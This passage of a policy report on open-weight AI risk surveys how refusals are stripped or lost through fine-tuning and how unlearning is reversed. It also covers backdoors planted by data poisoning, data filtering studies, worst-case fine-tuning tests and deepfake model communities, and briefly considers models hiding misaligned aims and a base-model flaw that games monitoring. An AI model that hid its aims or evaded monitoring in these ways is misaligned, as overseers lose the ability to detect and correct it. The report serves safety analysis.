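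Whoever runs the model therefore has to supply the safeguards around it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for organizations that want to use such a model as an agent. Before connecting it to real data, they should decide who owns the system, who monitors it and who can stop it. This is sensible advice, but a careless organization can ignore it.

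The original developer can't withdraw the model either, though AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a benefit of this: no provider can change or discontinue a model that people depend on.

Developers build refusals into a model's weights, usually late in training, so anyone who copies the weights gets the refusals too. But people with modest technical skill can remove the refusals cheaply, often with little loss of the model's ability.

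Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. That is about 0.2 percent of the 3 million models Hugging Face had by September. The count is rough. A label doesn't prove that the removal worked, and in one uploader's own tests, a modified GLM-5.3 still refused 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Some of the models are presumably compressed copies of others, but the count also misses models that people share privately or without a label.

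The small percentage isn't very reassuring, because one good copy of each strong model with its safeguards removed is enough for everyone who wants it, and most users never have to remove a safeguard themselves. Hugging Face has taken down at least one such copy, but many remain. Some people have legitimate reasons to use them, such as the security work that commercial models refused to do during the break-in at Hugging Face. The largest models are less accessible, with or without their refusals intact, because few people have the hardware to run them.

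Developers have also tried to remove knowledge of dangerous subjects from finished models, a technique called unlearning. In tests that Bengio and colleagues cite, further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed it, probably because the knowledge was still in the model. A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and seldom changes them. If so, unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge without removing it.

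### Losing safeguards by accident

People can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. A company might fine-tune a model on harmless customer-service records and find that the new version answers requests the original would have refused. If none of the training examples includes a refusal, the training does nothing to preserve the model's tendency to refuse, and can weaken it while changing other behavior.

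In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material while leaving other processing unchanged. They then trained the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The protection quickly wore off, and the models regained much of their ability to answer questions about dangerous biology, although the text wasn't chosen to teach them that subject.

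Accidental loss of safeguards probably affects more people than deliberate removal, since far more people want a model that writes good reports than one that helps with crimes. It is also easier to prevent. Someone who wants to keep the refusals can test the model before and after fine-tuning and add examples of appropriate refusals to the training data. But many hobbyists don't test their models. For example, nobody had benchmarked rico03's version of Qwen3.8-27B or checked its safeguards.

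### How flaws pass from model to model

A derivative model starts with its parent's weights, so it usually inherits its parent's flaws, and each new modification can add more. If a model goes through four rounds of changes, and each has a hypothetical 10 percent chance of weakening a safeguard without anyone noticing, the chance that the final version has at least one such weakness is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 percent. Nobody has measured the real rate.

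Someone who modifies a model may also add a flaw on purpose. One such flaw is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to create a backdoor, whatever the model's size. When more people handle a model, more of them have the chance to add one, and it is harder to find out who did.

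Good records would help, but nothing forces them to stay with the model. The model card is a separate file, and whoever uploads a derivative writes a new one or leaves it blank. The study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face found that many people write very little. Copying the old card can be worse, because its safety results describe a model that the new user isn't running. If someone merges two models by averaging their weights, neither parent's test results apply to the merged model.

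Fixes often fail to reach derivative models for similar reasons. When a base developer fixes an open model, existing derivatives still contain the old weights. Their makers would have to download the new base, repeat their fine-tuning and check that everything still works. Some will have lost interest by then, and those who removed the safeguards deliberately have no reason to install better ones. If each generation of derivatives depended on the one before, and half the makers in each generation updated their models, only one in eight third-generation models would get the fix.

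### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Because a developer can't fix copies of a model after releasing it, some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI and AISI, did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons.

They screened the training data in two stages. The first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents. More than 91 percent of the training documents contained too few of those terms to need further checking. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labeled examples, then judged whether the rest were dangerous or ordinary biology. Screening used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the main model.

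The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One used unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the second stage and deleted every document the word list had caught, about 8 percent of the main training set and 9 percent of the material for the final phase. This removed a lot of harmless text, but they found no loss of general ability.

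On the standard multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that models could answer without reading them. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

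The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, had lasted at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' scores.

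This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive modification, but the attack was small. It took 17 hours on two data-center processors, which a student could afford to rent. A well-funded group could train for much longer on better material. The models were also small (Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights) and deliberately undertrained by commercial standards.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone gives it. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer in front of each question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking helped defend against this, but no combination of defenses held when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right abstract could also read it without a model. That is true for a single fact, but less so for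 an agent that can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds.

Researchers also tried teaching the models false biology to make the truth harder to learn. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also estimate before release what the most capable attacker could do with the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI for gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who couldn't train such a model from scratch but had expert staff, good data and at least a million dollars for computing. Acting as that attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

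In biology, the modified model beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3. In hacking, the extra training helped little. The model scored below o3, and neither could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures had little to do with security. For example, it managed its time badly and gave up on promising approaches too early.

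OpenAI calls a model's biological ability "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model fell short of that level in both areas, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, but even that may be an overestimate, because they didn't give the rival open models the same extra training.

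This kind of test addresses the complaint that evaluations cover a base model but not the versions people make from it. It can still miss things. The researchers had limited data and used simple tools, and they didn't try to restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. A model's worst case can also get worse after release as people find better ways to train and use it. The results apply only to the model tested. Open models from 2026 are much better at the long tasks that gpt-oss failed, so a new release needs its own test.

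Wallace and colleagues also examined whether OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss's training data had made a difference. The company had filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology datasets had not been halved. The two models then did about equally well in biology.

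Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering didn't work. But halving a dataset is very different from what O'Brien and colleagues did. If a model sees a fact in 50 documents instead of 100, it will probably still learn it. The two results are consistent if filtering works only when it removes nearly all the material on a subject.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI made one of the few attempts to filter hacking material out of a large open model's training. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning. Before releasing the weights, it removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

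The company then measured the difference on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for the older Kimi K3 and a rival open model on the same test:

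| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But the unfiltered version had gained 57 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain, so anyone who downloads the weights still gets a far better hacking tool than the previous release.

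Part of the explanation is that Moonshot AI started late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the company couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. The scores also don't measure how easily someone could restore the lost ability. An attacker would have to regain only nine and a half points, and security exercises to train the model on are widely available.

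Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability, and it judged that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That fits AISI's finding that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, the leading closed model in June. But Moonshot's standard, like marginal risk, loosens as other developers release stronger models.

### Why filtering suits some dangers better than others

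Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering lasts longest when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does much less against simple tendencies, such as using offensive language or agreeing to harmful requests. A model needs many specific facts to work on a dangerous virus, and it can't easily infer them. But it is already able to be rude, and a few examples may be enough to bring that out.

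Hacking is also difficult to filter because breaking into a program takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing one. Moonshot could delete exercises labeled as security, but it couldn't delete the knowledge of how software works without ruining the model's ability to program, which is a large part of what its customers want.

A narrow scientific topic is also hard to filter, even though there is less to remove, because the surrounding field stays in the training data. A model that knows the rest of virology may need only a few papers to learn the missing part, or may infer some of it.

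This is a serious problem for models near AGI. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn from fewer examples will need more extensive filtering, but it seems likely. A system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do should also be able to study an unfamiliar subject, as a graduate student does. Filtering might then delay a malicious user only for as long as the system takes to read the literature. It could still help if the most dangerous details aren't in any public source.

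### Misuse and misaligned goals

All these tests concern misuse, in which a model helps a person who wants to cause harm. A misaligned model would pursue aims its developers didn't intend, even if every user meant well. The evidence on safeguards applies only partly to misalignment.

Filtering the training data might limit the damage, because a model with bad aims and no knowledge of virology would be less able to start a pandemic. But no particular set of documents contains a model's aims, so a developer couldn't easily filter them out. If late training creates good aims and further training can disturb them, as with refusals, people who fine-tune a model could damage its alignment without noticing. This is an inference from how other tendencies behave, and aims could be sturdier.

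The closest thing to a direct test comes from studies that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models then gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects. So fine-tuning on one narrow task can affect a model's behavior far outside that task. But bad advice is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed what a model was trying to achieve. To show that, researchers would have to find the model working toward the same end across many long tasks, even when this made its assigned work harder, which these experiments didn't do.

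If a base model picked up a bad aim during its original training, fine-tuning might also hide the aim without removing it, just as unlearning can leave knowledge in place. Thousands of derivatives could then seem well behaved while still having that aim. Open weights would at least let outsiders look for it and try to train it away.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI, lists loss of control as an unacceptable outcome but not as a risk that open release makes worse. Its stated reason is that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases this danger. That may fairly describe the evidence in 2026, but Z.ai releases some of the strongest open models, and a lack of evidence is weak reassurance when so few experiments address the question.

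### What many different copies would do to shared failures

Identical copies of an AGI would all share the same faults. Different versions might fail at different times and in different ways, so some could still work when others failed. Whether this makes people safer depends on how much damage a single failure can do.

Imagine 100 copies of a model, each with a 5 percent chance of a dangerous flaw. On average five will have it, but the risk looks very different if they all inherit one flaw than if each develops its own:

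| Where the flaw comes from | At least one copy has it | Twenty or more copies have it |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 share it | 5% | 5% |
| Each copy develops it independently | 99.4% | About 1 in 10 million |

Variety among modified copies almost rules out a mass failure but makes it nearly certain that some copy will be dangerous. This variety would be a protection if the other 95 or so copies could contain the dangerous ones, but it would be a disaster if a single unsafe AGI is enough for a catastrophe, as Yudkowsky believes.

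Real derivatives fall somewhere between these extremes, but they probably share more flaws than their number suggests, because most descend from a few base models and people tend to modify them in similar ways. According to the framework that Z.ai helped write, a flaw in a popular base, such as an ability to game the monitoring meant to catch bad behavior, can cause failures in many products at once. Such a flaw could spread to nearly every derivative, and it would remain in any whose makers didn't install the fix.

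## How open image-generation communities responded to deepfakes

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so preventing misuse depends heavily on whether people in open communities choose to show restraint. Sexual deepfakes are the best-documented test of this. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image or video of a real person doing something they never did. *Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 98 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic. Most of the people in them are women, and few consented. The problem has been public since 2017, long enough to see how communities respond.

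### Face-swapping software and its makers

In 2017 an anonymous Reddit user posted the first widely available face-swapping program. Reddit banned the forum devoted to it in February 2018, under public pressure. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that many members moved to MrDeepfakes, a website that hosted fake videos and had a forum for their makers. The program survived too, because people had copied it to GitHub, where programmers share code, and built new projects on it.

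Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied one of those projects in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*. They chose it because its leaders had publicly opposed fake pornography made without consent. With the leaders' permission, they recruited eleven people through the project's chat server, including developers, moderators and users, and interviewed them, usually for about an hour. All eleven were men, with a median of two years on the project. The researchers also observed how people worked together on GitHub and in the chat.

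The participants felt responsible for their code and for behavior in their own forums, but much less for what strangers did with the software. One said that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting. The leaders refused to help anyone make pornography and banned people who asked, even when the person depicted might have agreed, because they had no way to check. Refusing help was a real restraint because the software was hard to use and beginners needed support. But one leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography, and he ignored it because the reports helped him fix bugs.

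The leaders said the project's license left them no control over its use. Like other free-software licenses, it guarantees Stallman's Freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose. One participant said "there is no takesies-backsies". The current leaders had chosen the license, but by then they could change it only by getting the consent of many anonymous contributors or rewriting the whole program. A moderator thought giving up open-source status would "kill the project".

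The project's leaders also considered adding a filter against pornography, or a watermark to identify fakes. They decided against it because anyone could remove the filter, and they expected users to switch to a fork with neither the filter nor the project's rules. One participant was more hopeful because he thought most people who wanted to make pornography had little interest in how the software worked. He expected a restriction to stop many of them, though not good programmers. The leaders never tried a restriction, so the project never found out who was right.

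Many participants also thought deepfakes were inevitable. They said that if their project shut down, people would use another one, so stopping would only delay deepfakes. One leader made this argument about an attempt to influence an election, in which someone had probably used the project's software. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to one's own work, and it has the same weakness. If all contributors reason this way, none of them will stop, even though each may be right that the others would carry on.

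Some participants argued that spreading deepfakes would protect people by teaching them to distrust video. Such distrust might help against political fakes, but it does little for someone depicted in a sexual one. As Qiwei and colleagues point out, the person is humiliated whether or not viewers believe the image, and the forums that share these images routinely label them as fake. Researchers have often overlooked this harm too. Qiwei and colleagues reviewed 39 widely cited technical papers on defending against deepfakes and found that 34 never mentioned sexual images, five mentioned them in passing, and none offered a defense designed for the people depicted.

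Outside pressure seems to have influenced the project more than its members' doubts did. Google had removed it from search results, GitHub had made visitors log in to see it, and Discord had banned some of its members. A leader told the interviewers that the public statement on ethics was a response to this pressure. He also removed pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift the login rule. He said misuse of the software wouldn't make him feel particularly bad, but he would mind if something went viral with the project's name on it.

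Eleven volunteers from one project can't represent every developer of such software, and they had reason to present themselves well. They are probably more scrupulous than the average developer. A rival project linked directly to a pornographic website, and Widder and colleagues heard that it hadn't faced the same restrictions.

### Cleaning the training data

Open image models made the problem much larger. In August 2022, the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which creates pictures from written descriptions. Modified open-weight models of this kind have since become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to Casper and colleagues.

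Within months, Stability AI had removed sexual images from the training data for version 2.0, which it released that November (Fortune, 2022). Many users protested. A moderator of a group that made explicit images argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting certain things. The Decoder also reported that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that no critic had explained why a model should include both sexual content and pictures of children. He added that users could still train the new model on sexual material themselves.

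Cleaning the data improved the new model, but people could still use the old one. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version, which Stability AI says it didn't release, was still the most popular model for generating explicit images. "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. In late 2024, a case study published by the nonprofit Partnership on AI (2024) found that people who made child abuse images still mostly used models derived from the earlier version.

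The earlier model was trained on images from LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web, compiled by a German nonprofit. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included hundreds of links to known child abuse images. His methods included comparing the dataset with digital fingerprints of such images.

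LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, the day it learned of the report, and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. It complained that it had heard the news from a journalist, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Child-protection organizations then gave LAION millions of fingerprints, so it could find matching links without anyone opening them. On August 30, 2024, it published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed, about one in every 2.6 million. LAION (2024) thinks more than half of those links were already dead. It also offered a stricter version, about 3 percent smaller than the original, that left out most of the sexual images.

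This is the best example in this history of openness helping. An outsider could check LAION's data because it was public, and LAION then corrected it. The stricter version of the dataset probably matters more for future models than the removal of the 2,236 links, since it addresses the combination that worried Mostaque.

Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on the old data. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The old version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face until the day before the cleaned dataset came out, and by then people had been copying it for almost two years. The company Runway took it down a few days after a researcher asked why it was still there, but described the removal as planned.

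### Thousands of models of real people

Many people who make deepfakes now use small add-on files that teach an image model to depict one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted such files on Civitai, the hub for image generation. Uploaders could label a model "Celebrity", and nearly all models with that label were for making realistic pictures of a real person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December.

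The 100 most popular of the 34,439 models accounted for only about a tenth of the downloads, so demand extended far beyond a few film stars. Of these 100, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. More than a thousand of all the models had a label referring to Instagram, and at least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular model families on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were for depicting identifiable people. About 90 percent of these were on Civitai, and 96 percent depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent.

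These figures don't measure how many sexual images people made, because people can use a downloaded model to make any number of images, or none. The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. Only 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models were labeled "sexy" and far fewer had an explicit label, but uploaders had a good reason to avoid such labels.

A fairly small group did most of the uploading. The models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975. Half the accounts shared only one model, so the other 1,400 or so uploaded 96 percent of the total. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs could have slowed the supply by banning the most active uploaders.

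Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its site but allowed models that could make them, as long as the models' sample pictures were modest. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described a 2023 Civitai feature that let users offer a reward for a model they wanted. Many of the requests were for models of female celebrities and influencers, and at least one was for a model of a private person with almost no public presence online.

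Civitai was stricter about images of children. It banned realistic depictions of minors, said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making abuse images, and removed five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model openly intended for realistic pictures of minors. They could only have found models whose names or descriptions revealed that purpose, but Civitai seems to have enforced the rules it cared about.

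### When payment companies objected

In spring 2025 Civitai began to restrict models of real people, under pressure from its payment processors. It first stopped users from earning money with such content and made it harder to find, as 404 Media reported. Its card processor still cut the site off from May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month Civitai banned models of real people altogether. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so payment pressure was probably not the only reason. Tensor.Art, another hub, restricted pornography and celebrity models that July and also blamed payment companies.

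Payment companies had power over the hubs but little over the people who uploaded the models. Hawkins and colleagues counted a total of only about $1,500 in tips to the uploaders of all 34,439 models. Most evidently did not upload models for the tips, and many were willing to keep sharing for free.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removing their models. Users had already begun organizing on Discord to save the models, and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one-seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, but some of the others went elsewhere. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful uses, found that about 12 percent of such models on one archive site had been banned from the hub they came from. Some uploaders also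 disguised words in their descriptions to get past moderators' keyword searches.

The ban made some models harder to get. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the people who make these images, found that they moved to file-sharing services and private exchanges. One complained that people now had to make new models privately, and that models of two celebrities were nowhere to be found. People who were only curious may have given up, though a determined person could still get what they wanted.

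### What stayed on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's policy was stricter than Civitai's had been. It prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and any content published without their consent. But the company mostly waited for complaints before enforcing it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the 5,000 models were still available more than a week after 404 Media reported them. Hugging Face later removed some of them.

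Hugging Face was still hosting tools for making fake nude images a year later. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, published in June 2026, describes tools that targeted members of Congress, one of the country's top judges and other political figures. A single user had uploaded more than a dozen. Other tools on the site targeted well-known entertainers, including women who had become famous as teenagers. Most of the users Transformer had identified in 2025 appeared to have kept their accounts, though Hugging Face had deleted some or all of their files. The company did not reply to Transformer before publication.

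The following month, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where people can run models in a web browser. The researchers, from the watchdog group AI Forensics, collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used the language model GLM-5.2 to read the code of those that produced pictures or video. Only 3 percent of these checked their output for sexual content, and none checked users' requests. The researchers also tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven undressed her.

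They then set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded requests but always returned an error message. In one week the Spaces received 1,081 different requests, 73 percent of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent (about 650) asked to undress or sexualize a person in a picture, and 6.7 percent (about 50) concerned a minor. Only 3.6 percent concerned somebody recognizable, so most targets were not celebrities.

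An AI model sorted the requests, and Bouchaud and Semenzin checked only a sample of its decisions. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Some users who got an error message may have reworded their request and tried again, which would inflate the share of sexual requests if people seeking sexual images were more persistent. Bouchaud and Semenzin think the true share is higher, because they never advertised their Spaces for sexual use. Either way, hundreds of sexual requests in a week is a lot for a few unknown Spaces.

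Hugging Face can't blame this on open weights, because it can switch off a Space on its site or require a filter, even though it can't reach a model on someone's own computer. In August the researchers built a prototype that automatically found Spaces able to make such images. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) presents it as evidence that Hugging Face could do the same. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, had already written to the company in a letter dated July 30, citing the researchers' test in which seven of the nine tools worked (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

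### Laws against the images, and then the tools

The Take It Down Act, which the US Congress passed in spring 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires websites to remove such images after a victim reports them. MrDeepfakes shut down about a week after the act passed, but it is uncertain whether the law was the cause.

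*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined activity on other sites after the law and the closure. The researchers compared forum sections for sexual deepfakes with other sections of the same sites, which helps to separate the effect of these events from a site's general growth. The deepfake sections grew faster in five of seven comparisons. The researchers found no sign that overall deepfake activity had slowed, and concluded that the law and the closure had mainly moved it to other sites.

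The study came out in February 2026, though, before the May deadline for websites to set up the removal process. It tests whether the new criminal penalties and the loss of a major site discouraged people, but not whether faster removal helps victims. Forum posts are also only a rough guide to how many people are harmed.

Other countries have had similar experiences. After Britain made it a crime to share these images, abuse shifted to encrypted apps and to websites that ignored the law, according to Qiwei and colleagues. South Korea banned possessing them, but the tools for making them remained easy to get.

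Most of these laws concern images. As of June 2026, according to Transformer, neither the United States nor Britain had a law in force against distributing the tools that make them, though Britain had passed one. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The safeguard requirement could matter a great deal for Spaces with no filter. It is less clear how the ban applies to add-on files, which do nothing until combined with a model. The ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

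### Who acted, how late, and with what result

| Response | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit bans its deepfake forum (2018) | 3 months after the forum drew wide attention | Many members move to MrDeepfakes |
| Stability AI cleans its training data (2022) | 3 months after Stable Diffusion came out | Offenders keep using an older version |
| LAION withdraws its dataset (2023) | Same day it learned of the problem | Clean data for new models, no change to old ones |
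| Civitai bans models of real people (2025) | 30 months after the first one appeared | Over 5,000 reappear on Hugging Face |
| MrDeepfakes closes (2025) | 7 years after Reddit's ban | Activity continues on other sites |
| The EU bans the tools (2026) | 9 years after the first program | Too early to tell |

The organizations that acted against deepfakes had a reputation to protect or depended on someone else's services. Individual contributors did less. The leaders of the face-swapping project made an honest effort within their own forums, but they weren't willing to make the software less effective. On Civitai, the largest documented collective effort was to save the banned models.

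The harm mostly moved elsewhere, and there is no good evidence that it fell. It might have grown faster without these measures, since getting around each ban took some time and skill. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people made before or after any of the measures, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

Closed models have not prevented this abuse either. In about a week around the start of 2026, people asked Grok, Elon Musk's commercial chatbot, for 4.4 million images, up from about 311,000 the week before. Qiwei and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 3 million were sexualized, including at least 23,000 of children. The company that runs Grok could change it for every user at once if it chose to.

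### How far the comparison with AGI holds

Of everything in the deepfake case, the excuses people made apply most directly to AGI. A contributor to a near-AGI model could just as easily say that the license allows any use, that adding a filter would only lead someone to fork the project, and that someone else would build the model anyway. The last excuse might sound even more convincing when rival companies and governments really are racing to build AGI.

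Deepfakes have visible victims, who can complain, sue and talk to journalists, and reporters found the models by searching a public website. A dangerous AGI might give no such warning, particularly if it behaved well until it was able to do damage. It is discouraging that communities responded slowly even when the victims were easy to identify. But the builders of these tools were mostly men and the victims were mostly women, so the builders had little to fear for themselves. An AGI that might kill everyone would threaten its builders too, which could make them much more careful if they believed the threat was real.

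Deepfakes also harm people one at a time. Each case can be devastating, so preventing some is worthwhile even if others continue. If a ban removed 80 percent of the tools and people used the rest no more than before, it would prevent roughly 80 percent of the harm. A similar ban on AGI could leave most of the danger in place if a single use were enough to cause a catastrophe. If 100 groups each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, taking the model away from 80 of them would lower the overall chance only from 99.4 percent to 64 percent.

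Society also had nine years to learn from its mistakes with deepfakes. Reddit's ban failed to contain deepfakes, hubs started with narrow rules and later broadened them, and lawmakers shifted their focus from the images to the tools. If AGI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks, society will not have that long to correct its mistakes.

The comparison with deepfakes is too pessimistic in one respect. Making deepfakes takes only a small file and a home computer, so many people can do it undetected. A near-AGI model would probably need far more hardware, at least at first, so fewer people could run a copy after a hub deleted it.

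## What safety research and tools open communities have produced

Image-generation communities did little to limit deepfakes, but other open communities have spent years building tools to study and test models. Defenders of these communities sometimes give them too much credit. Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government have also published safety tools, and many academic studies need only a model that researchers can download. A university study of Qwen, for example, supports the case for open weights but doesn't show that volunteers do safety research.

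### Models saved partway through training

Most developers publish only the finished model, so outsiders can't see when it learned a particular fact or habit. EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer group, tried to fix this. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. There are eight sizes, each trained once on a public dataset called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Within each set of eight, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training, along with a tool for looking up the text the model had been trained on by each point.

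The saved copies let researchers rerun part of a model's training with one thing changed. In one experiment, Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7 percent of the training text, then reran that part of the training. The retrained models relied less on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do, and the largest one tested, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favoring the stereotypes to going against them. Since nothing else differed, the pronouns must have caused the change. The models became only slightly worse at predicting text.

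Another experiment tested whether models memorize more of what they read late in training, as several of the researchers had expected. The team gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Memorized passages turned up at about the same rate throughout training, so a developer can't protect private text by placing it early. Biderman and colleagues suggest placing it first anyway, because the developer then has a better chance of noticing memorization before training ends.

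Other researchers have used the copies to study their own questions. *Hidden Holes* (2024), for example, examines how the structure of information in each layer changes during training. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on Pythia, later led the "Deep Ignorance" study of filtering dangerous biology out of training data.

EleutherAI didn't do this alone. Stability AI supplied the computing power, and several of the researchers worked for companies or universities.

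### A shared way to test models

EleutherAI also maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, software that runs the same tests on different models in the same way. This consistency matters because the way a researcher asks a question can change a model's score greatly. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) compared two common formats on a set of difficult school science questions. The first gives the model only the question, and the software checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The second also lists the answers with letters beside them, and the model has to choose a letter.

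| Model | Score without lettered answers | Score with lettered answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral 7B beats Llama 2 7B by about 7 points in one question format and 30 in the other. On an easier set of questions, GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 72.4 percent to 26.5 percent, about what guessing would score, when it had to answer by choosing a letter. This effect could mislead someone testing for dangerous knowledge, because a model that does badly on virology questions may only be bad at choosing letters.

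The harness reduces this problem by giving every test a default format and reporting a margin of error with each score. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval* page, hundreds of papers have relied on the harness, and dozens of organizations, including Nvidia and Nous Research, use it internally.

Hugging Face used the harness for its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Some people fine-tuned their models to suit the exact format of the tests, which could raise a model's rank without improving the model. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025, according to Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation software.

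Closed models are harder to test this way. Many standard tests require the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, which many companies' services don't reveal. Running large sets of tests through a paid service is also expensive for independent researchers. Biderman and colleagues complain that the field now lets developers "grade their own homework".

### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

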